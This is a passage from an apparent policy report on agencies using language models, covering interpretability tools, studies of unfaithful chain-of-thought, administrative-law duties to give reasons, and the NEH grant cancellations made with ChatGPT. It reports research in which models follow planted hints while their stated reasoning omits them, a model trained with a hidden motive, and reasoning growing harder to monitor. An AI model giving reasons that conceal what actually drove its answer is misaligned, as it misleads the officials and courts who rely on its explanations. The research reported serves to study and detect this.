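Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more general tool, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Researchers train one copy of a language model to describe a list of numbers from inside the original model, and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. They score the result by how closely the reconstruction matches the original numbers. In one example, while the original model was writing a couplet, the tool's output described "rabbit" as a planned rhyme before the model reached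 the end of the line.

Anthropic tested the tool on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Two auditors tried to identify the motive without access to the training data that had created it. The one using the tool succeeded in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, though the one using other tools succeeded in less than 3 per cent.

The descriptions can also be false. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Staff can catch such an error by checking the text, but they cannot check a statement about the model's reasoning in the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries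 to confirm them by other methods.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for caution. It reports that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical comparisons that some were positive by chance, and the standard analysis did not correct for this. When an agency is given an explanation of its model, it should ask whether the same method would have produced one for an untrained network.

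Two leading research groups have recently moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that a Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic over the year to December 2026. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these work together. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour from a model's internal activity and investigating its causes afterwards.

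Lindsey attributes the change mostly to urgent safety needs, so complete explanations may still be possible. But an agency writing a rule in 2027 shouldn't count on having one. To produce one, the agency would also need access to the model's internal activity, which customers who rent a commercial model normally don't get.

Even with that access, interpretability may not be the best way to do the job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. An agency that already has a few thousand labelled comments may gain more from training a classifier on them than from looking for a neuron that responds to objections.

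### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

It is much easier to ask the model for its reasons, or to read the intermediate steps it writes before answering. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. An unfaithful explanation can still be clear and sensible, so staff can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it.

Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this by giving 12 openly available models hints that pointed to wrong answers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each of several hints. If the model switched to the suggested answer, Young counted it as influenced by the hint. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. In the 10,276 cases of influence, it did so 69.7 per cent of the time, but the rate depended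 heavily on the hint:

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

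The rate at which the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent between models, and larger models were not reliably better. These figures are approximate. When Richard Young used a combination of keywords and three other language models as the judge, the overall rate rose to 82.6 per cent, and one model's rate rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. Some models may also have changed their answers by chance rather than because of the hint, since each had answered the questions without a hint only once. Still, by either measure, the reasoning left out the hint in at least one case in six, even though most of the hints were blunt and easy to mention.

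An agency could accidentally give a hint like this. Suppose an official adds to the prompt that most short letters in this batch come from a campaign and contain nothing new. The model might then reject the boat owner's line about the cod and explain that the line gives no evidence, without mentioning the official's remark.

People who see only the final answer learn even less. Using a keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' intermediate reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases. In 55.4 per cent, the model acknowledged the hint only in the intermediate reasoning, and in 11.8 per cent it did not acknowledge it at all. An agency that stores a model's explanations should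 therefore store the intermediate reasoning too, if the supplier provides it.

Other researchers have looked for signs that a model's answer is fixed before it writes any reasons. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models yes-or-no questions on four subjects. They trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict each answer from the model's internal activity just before the reasoning began.

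The probe's score is how often it would rank a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored above 0.98 on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, mostly above 0.9 on sports, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic puzzles, where the models benefited most from working through the steps. So for many of the easier questions, the reasoning seems to have been largely a justification for an answer the model had already reached.

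Cox and colleagues next altered the models' internal activity to push them towards the wrong answer. The models' reasoning often changed to fit that answer. One model that had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi wrote, after the change, that Messi was a basketball player, and drew the conclusion that followed. In other cases the models stated true facts that did not support their answer.

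Written reasoning can still affect the answer. When the researchers inserted misleading reasoning into the questions about anachronisms, every model changed its answer more than half the time. Larger models trained to reason at length may also depend more on what they write. In the one reasoning model the team tried, altering its internal activity seldom changed the answer. But deciding whether a letter contains an objection is a short yes-or-no task, much like the ones on which the models seemed to decide early.

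Probes might reveal influences that a model's written reasoning omits. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to detect when a hint had changed a model's answer, using cases in which the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Probes applied before the model began reasoning did about as well as a language model that read the full reasoning, and probes applied after it finished did better. The tests covered three small open models and known kinds of hint. An agency would need labelled examples of the influence it wanted to detect, so a probe is unlikely to catch one that nobody has thought of.

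Training a model to give better reasons may not reveal how it makes decisions either. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that a model's explanations matched the correct reason more often after further training. The researchers warn that this does not show that the explanations reflect how the model made its decision. For the same reason, an agency can't establish how a tool reached its output by checking whether experienced staff agree with the tool's explanations.

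As models improve, their written reasoning may reveal less about how they produce their output. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### The reasons an agency gives in court

American courts have long refused to uphold an agency's decision for reasons offered only afterwards. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while it was reorganising. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company on the same terms as other investors, citing earlier court decisions about the duties of company managers. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal, and it would not uphold the refusal for a better reason that the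 SEC might have given but hadn't.

The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, this time justifying it by its own experience and the purposes of the statute. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947. An agency may therefore keep a decision and change its reasons, but it has to adopt the new reasons itself in a new decision and can't have its lawyers supply them in court.

Suppose a critic asks why the comment tool did not flag the letter about the cod, and a lawyer puts the question to the language model. The model may output that the letter was an anecdote with no supporting data. It generates that answer from a new prompt, and could have generated it even if the original "no" had depended on the letter's length. If the agency quotes the answer in its brief, it offers a reason that came too late and may also be untrue.

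The problem is harder to detect when the language model writes its reasons before the agency issues the final rule. An official might ask a model which pollution limit to choose, accept its answer, and then ask it to write the justification. The published reasons would meet the timing requirement in *Chenery*, even though nobody had used them to choose the limit.

Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, acknowledge that agency staff may be unable to confirm that a model's justification reflects how it reached its recommendation. They still expect judges to uphold a rule if the agency considered the evidence, answered the main comments and gave a coherent explanation, and they doubt that judges will ask how the agency used AI unless something makes them suspicious. They are probably right, so the agency can't rely on the courts to catch a false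 account of the model's reasoning.

Justifying a decision after making it used to take work, and an official who struggled for a week to defend a limit might begin to doubt it. A language model can write a polished defence of a limit of 60 parts per billion in a minute, and an equally polished defence of 65 in the next. Officials should therefore ask for the best case for each option before they choose, and write down their own main reasons before asking for a draft. Jones and Ünel similarly think an agency is on firmer legal ground if a model sets out the advantages and disadvantages of three possible standards than if it proposes only one. This helps less if the model leaves out the best option.

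Judges occasionally question whether an agency's stated reason is its real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation that it was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The evidence showed that the Secretary of Commerce had wanted the question from early on and had looked for another department to request it. The Court concluded that the stated reason seemed contrived. A log of prompts could provide similar evidence that an official settled on a limit before asking the language model for reasons.

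### Accepting results without an explanation

There is a serious argument that none of this matters much, because agencies and courts regularly rely on things nobody can fully explain. A company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States, but it doesn't have to show how the drug works. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and its official label still describes the mechanism as unknown.

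Courts have accepted the same kind of evidence from regulators. In *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (1999), the D.C. Circuit reviewed EPA's new standards for fine particles. Researchers could not yet explain how the particles made people ill, but the judges held that the growing statistical evidence of harm justified new standards. They sent the standards back to EPA for a different reason, which the Supreme Court rejected in 2001. The plume formula also depends partly on curves that researchers fitted to measurements.

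Officials don't have to reveal how their minds work, either. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture in court about how he studied the evidence before setting fees at the Kansas City stockyards. Judges normally allow such questioning only when there is strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour.

Human explanations can be unfaithful too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave the pair's position as a reason. Similarly, a language model can follow a hint and then justify its answer on other grounds.

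The Federal Reserve's guidance supports part of the argument. It recommends evaluating the theory behind some models, but says that interpretability measures or comparison with other models "may be more practical" for others. An agency could run two language models from different developers and have staff read every comment that either one flags. If each model misses 100 of the 2,000 objections, both will miss about five of the same ones if their errors are unrelated, but 50 if half of each model's misses are shared. Models trained on similar text may well share errors, so the agency should measure the overlap on its labelled sample.

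The argument is persuasive when an agency can test the outcome well. Drug companies don't need to know how a drug works because they compare patients who took it with similar patients who didn't. If a fair test shows that the comment tool finds more distinct objections than staff do, an uncertain theory of how the tool works adds little to the case for using it.

An explanation still helps predict what will happen in cases the test did not cover. Once researchers discovered that grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme that breaks down certain drugs, they could warn patients about other drugs that depend on the same enzyme without waiting for a trial of each. An agency that lacks comparable knowledge of its language model has to run a new test when letters arrive in a new style or on a new subject.

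A model's stated reasons can also help staff check an answer, even if they don't describe how the model reached it. The agency can ask the tool to quote the sentence that contains the objection. Staff can then confirm that the sentence is in the letter and decide whether it is an objection. This works much less well when the tool finds no objection, because it has no sentence to quote.

An agency most needs an explanation when it can't test the outcome, as when EPA chooses an ozone limit. With an older model, it could at least defend the assumptions one by one. It can't defend a language model's recommendation that way, and the model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what produced the recommendation. But officials can still check those reasons as arguments. They can look up each cited study, see whether the model's output describes its findings correctly, and search for studies with contrary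 findings. If the argument is sound, officials can adopt it as their own, and they should be able to defend it without mentioning that it came from a language model.

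## Language models in actual government decisions

In the spring of 2025, two US officials canceled grants based on hundreds of ChatGPT answers they had not checked. Those who lost the grants sued, and the lawsuit forced the government to reveal in unusual detail what the officials had asked ChatGPT and how they used its answers.

### Cancelling humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) pays for research, books, museum exhibitions and archives. Outside experts review each application, staff and an advisory council make recommendations, and the agency's chair decides. NEH almost never cancels a grant. Adam Wolfson, who has worked there for about two decades, could remember only a couple of cancellations, and the ones he described involved people who had broken the terms of their grants.

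In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, explained how it chose them. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), so NEH staff rated grants made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for DEI. On 12 March two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted the matches into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

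Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted in a short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and give its reason in under 120 characters, or about 20 words. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

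ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, a scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws, and recordings of Boston Pops concerts. It also answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but no for a reading programme for veterans in west Texas, on the grounds that it "focuses on veterans".

These are the most striking examples from a long list, so they don't show how often ChatGPT was wrong. The wording of the question probably explains many of them. "Relate at all" is a very broad criterion, and a whaling museum's promise of an "inclusive" exhibition was enough to meet it. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had also inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted a yes. That is possible but unconfirmed, and the tool did sometimes answer no. Fox could have checked by asking a more neutral question about a hundred of the grants and comparing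 the answers.

The reasons were little help in checking the verdicts, because Fox had asked for the verdict first. Unless his version of ChatGPT worked through some steps beforehand, it produced each reason after the verdict, so the reason could not have affected the verdict.

Fox could have made a better check by comparing ChatGPT's answers with the judgment of NEH staff, who knew the projects. The staff had decided that these grants had nothing to do with DEI, so every yes from ChatGPT contradicted them. Anyone testing a language model would look at those cases first. Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word into the lists of grants to cancel. The government could not name a case in which he had considered a yes, disagreed with it and left the grant in place.

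The lists went to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons but noticed that some made no sense. On 1 April he told Fox that cancelling a project was unjustified where the stated reason showed that it had no DEI component. But he added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. The cancellation letters still went out under his name. Bank supervisors would say that McDonald had the expertise for effective challenge but not the standing.

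The letters told grantees that NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda and that their grants failed to comply with the agreed terms, although nobody had checked whether each grantee had complied. The letters did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

According to McMahon, DOGE cancelled 1,057 of the more than 1,400 grants as related to DEI, using lists that combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings. It cancelled the rest because the Biden administration had awarded them. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) goes further than the judge's findings by treating ChatGPT's output as the basis for all the cancellations.

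### What the court decided

Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees sued in May 2025. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the administrative record, none of which showed that anyone had used ChatGPT. In December McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete, because it had to include everything the decision-makers had considered, directly or indirectly. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. It withheld 96 as privileged until she ordered their release, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

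The grantees learned about the prompt only because they could demand internal files and question Fox under oath. People who challenge a regulation seldom get to do either. They usually have to work with the record the agency compiles, and if that record omits the agency's use of a language model, they may never know to ask about it.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment, because it may not withdraw money from private scholars and writers for expressing views it dislikes or for being associated with a previous president. It had also violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by selecting grants according to race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. One cancelled grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction. Fox agreed with ChatGPT that the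 film was DEI, explaining that it was "focused on a singular race". McMahon also found that DOGE had no power to cancel the grants, because Congress had given authority over them only to NEH's chair.

The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of each grant, and that any discrimination in the labels came from the tool. McMahon rejected this argument, writing that once the government adopts such classifications, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and acted on the answers.

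She ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but not to pay the grants immediately, because claims for money owed under a federal contract generally belong in a different court. The government appealed on 6 July, and the appeal was still open when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its docket in late August. The scholarly associations have a separate appeal over the government's closure of NEH offices and programmes, with argument scheduled for 29 May, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

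### Responsibility for prompts and answers

McMahon did not rule on whether ChatGPT was accurate enough for the job, or on how an agency should validate a language model. The grantees had also claimed that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, the standard courts usually apply to regulatory models. She left that claim undecided because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear it, and the grantees had already won on other grounds.

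The government would have lost even if its tool had identified DEI projects perfectly. McMahon wrote that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because the label was an unlawful reason for cancelling a grant. The ruling therefore offers little guidance for cases where an agency asks a lawful question and gets unreliable answers. Other courts don't have to follow it, and the appeals court may reverse it.

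Its reasoning about responsibility could still apply well beyond grants. If an agency uses a prompt to sort cases, the prompt contains the standard the agency actually applies, even if it gives a different one in its official letters. Lawyers should review that prompt as carefully as they would review a regulation. In this case, they might have noticed that Congress had told NEH to support work on the cultures of minority and tribal communities, while Fox's question flagged such projects for cancellation.

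Agencies are also responsible for what they leave out of a prompt. Fox admitted he had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from classifying grants by race, and McMahon counted this against the government. An agency that buys a commercial model may have no contractual right to learn how the developer trained it, but after this ruling the agency would be unwise to offer that ignorance as a defence.

Ascher points out that courts very rarely see such direct evidence of an official's motives. Some officials may conclude that they should stop keeping their prompts. But the December ruling suggests that prompts and answers belong in the administrative record if they helped decide the outcome. An agency that has deleted them also can't prove that its tool worked well.

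### Contracts, regulations and comments

DOGE's review of Veterans Affairs contracts had a similar weakness. It used a language model to look for contracts that did not directly support patient care. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the software gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model also got basic facts wrong, valuing some contracts worth about $35,000 at $34 million. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as candidates for cancellation, and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them. The department said that the career staff responsible for its contracts had taken part in reviewing them. It is unclear how much weight they gave to the model's label, or whether they would have chosen the same contracts without it.

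Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, describe a more ambitious DOGE proposal, which the *Washington Post* obtained in the summer of 2025. The plan was to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026 and save 93 per cent of the working hours. A person would have 12 minutes to review each proposal to remove a rule. The plan allowed a hundredth of a second for each public comment, which is too short for anyone to read it. At that speed, the 100,000 comments in the earlier example would take 17 minutes instead of 5,000 hours.

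SweetREX, the Gemini-based tool for reviewing regulations, came out of this effort. The *Post* reported that the Department of Housing and Urban Development had used an AI tool to reach decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. One employee told the paper that the tool had made several errors, such as wrongly finding that a regulation went beyond the statute. This single account doesn't include an error rate. The large number of repeals that the plan anticipated for the autumn had not appeared when Ascher and Lewis wrote, and they did not know what had happened to the proposal.

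Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so an agency gains nothing in court by reporting that a language model classified a rule as unnecessary. The model's errors could still do damage before a case reaches court. If it wrongly labels a safety rule as not required by law, staff may spend months on a repeal that a judge will strike down. If it fails to flag an obsolete rule, staff may never look at that rule.

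Ascher and Lewis cite reports that senior Transportation Department officials planned to have Gemini draft proposed rules "in a matter of minutes or even seconds". According to ProPublica, the department's general counsel told staff that he wanted rules that were good enough, not perfect. ProPublica also reported that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published. A proposed rule normally goes through internal review and then public comment, so other people would see the draft. It is unclear from the reports whether any of them would trace its factual statements back to their sources.

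EPA's plan is the most cautious of the four. The agency intends to use AI to help sort and categorise public comments, and says that "human supervision and input are still required throughout comment processing". But EPA does not say in its statement whether staff will read a sample of the comments the tool sets aside, or how many missed objections it would tolerate.

### Whether an agency must explain the tool

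In an article for a symposium on AI and the Administrative Procedure Act, Ascher and Lewis argue that the duty to explain and defend a model, familiar from *Sierra Club v. Costle*, already covers these uses. A language model is also a method, and its known faults include inventing facts, agreeing with users who are wrong, and losing track of long documents. They conclude that an agency using a language model to make a rule must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the answers, and why it considers the results reliable.

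They also argue that the Act requires people to do some of the thinking. The D.C. Circuit has said that officials may fail in their duty to consider comments if they rely on "severely skewed staff summaries", and a language model's summary could be skewed too. This is a good argument because an agency can test for skew. If a labelled sample shows that the tool catches 98 per cent of trade associations' objections but only 70 per cent of boat owners', officials who rely on it are getting a skewed account.

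Ascher and Lewis also make a weaker argument. Courts can disqualify an official whose mind is unalterably closed, and the two suggest that the right settings could make a language model equally closed to persuasion. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, no challenger has ever met this standard. The standard also concerns the official who makes the decision, and that official can still read a comment and change course even if the model's output stays the same.

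Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional. It covers agencies that would approve a model's output without scrutiny, and they leave more modest uses for later.

The opposing view is that courts should judge an agency's final reasons and the evidence in its record, regardless of who or what wrote the first draft. Officials have always signed documents that junior staff or contractors drafted, and judges don't normally ask who wrote them. Jones and Ünel expect judges to treat AI the same way. This approach is also practical, because a judge can compare an agency's reasons with its evidence but has little basis for deciding whether one prompt was better than another. And if agencies had to defend every use of a language model, opponents could delay a sound rule in court even when the model had only corrected grammar.

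Supporters of AI in government also doubt that rubber-stamping will be common. A former general counsel of DOGE wrote in the same publication that agencies would still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after using the tools. Ascher himself thinks language models could be good at reviewing research, setting out competing views and finding weaknesses in a draft, as long as accountable officials can meaningfully check the work.

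The most obvious benefit is speed. Fox and Cavanaugh went from their first meeting with NEH's leaders to the mass cancellation in three weeks, but they saved much of that time by not reading the applications. A more useful measure of speed would include the time people need to check the model's answers properly.

Using one model with one prompt can be more consistent than relying on twenty officials, who might apply twenty different standards. But ChatGPT received the same question about the two veterans' projects and gave answers that are hard to reconcile. A mistake in the prompt can also do more harm than an official's misjudgment of one file, because it can affect every applicant. The NEH grantees had all gone through a single process, which is largely why McMahon let them sue as a class, and one ruling then covered all of them.

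### Evidence or only prose

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different uses in mind. Ascher and Lewis are thinking mainly of a tool whose output replaces an official's judgement. That output is evidence for the decision, much like the concentration that an air model predicts, and the agency should have to defend it in the same way. Their opponents are thinking of a tool that helps an official write down a judgement already made. Its output is only prose, and a court can assess the argument without knowing where the wording came from.

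One way to tell them apart is to imagine deleting everything the language model produced and asking what would still support the decision.

| Use | What the model supplied | What would be left without it |
|---|---|---|
| NEH grants | A yes or no, with a short reason | For grants that staff had rated "not applicable", no finding that they involved DEI |
| Veterans Affairs contracts | A label for each contract | Whatever staff learned from their own review |
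| Repealing regulations | A view on whether the law requires a rule | The statute, which a judge can read |
| Transportation Department drafts | The text of a proposed rule | The studies and data behind it, if staff have them |
| EPA comments | A category for each comment | The comments, if somebody reads them |

Fox used ChatGPT to write the "rationales" that filled a spreadsheet column. This looked like drafting, but for many grants the "yes" beside the rationale was the only finding that the project had anything to do with DEI. If nothing else in the file supports the result, an agency may have to defend the tool's output as evidence, even if it describes the tool as a drafting aid.

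Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, had the same defect, though it used no language model. To find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings, it took each person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count them as having earned that much while on benefits, and the government would demand money back.

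The arithmetic was correct and the software worked as intended, but an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no proper basis for one such debt, and it later repaid hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing the calculation would have found no error. Officials needed to ask what the result was evidence of, and the same question applies when ChatGPT answers yes based on a few lines about a museum.

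Drafting a rule can also affect the evidence for it, because a draft contains statements of fact and whoever writes it decides which studies to mention. In May 2025 a presidential commission on children's health published a report that cited nonexistent studies, and reporters found traces of ChatGPT in its references. The White House blamed formatting errors. A false citation like this in a proposed rule would be a defect in the evidence, even if officials had asked the tool only for help with the writing.

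An omission is harder to catch. If Gemini drafts a rule on lorry brakes and leaves out the one study that found longer stopping distances in the rain, every sentence in the draft could still be accurate. A court that reviewed only the final reasons would not notice the problem unless a commenter knew about the study. Staff at the Transportation Department can reduce this risk by choosing the evidence themselves before they ask for a draft, then checking each factual statement against a document in the record. This would take longer than a few minutes, but the department could then argue much more easily that the model had supplied only the prose.
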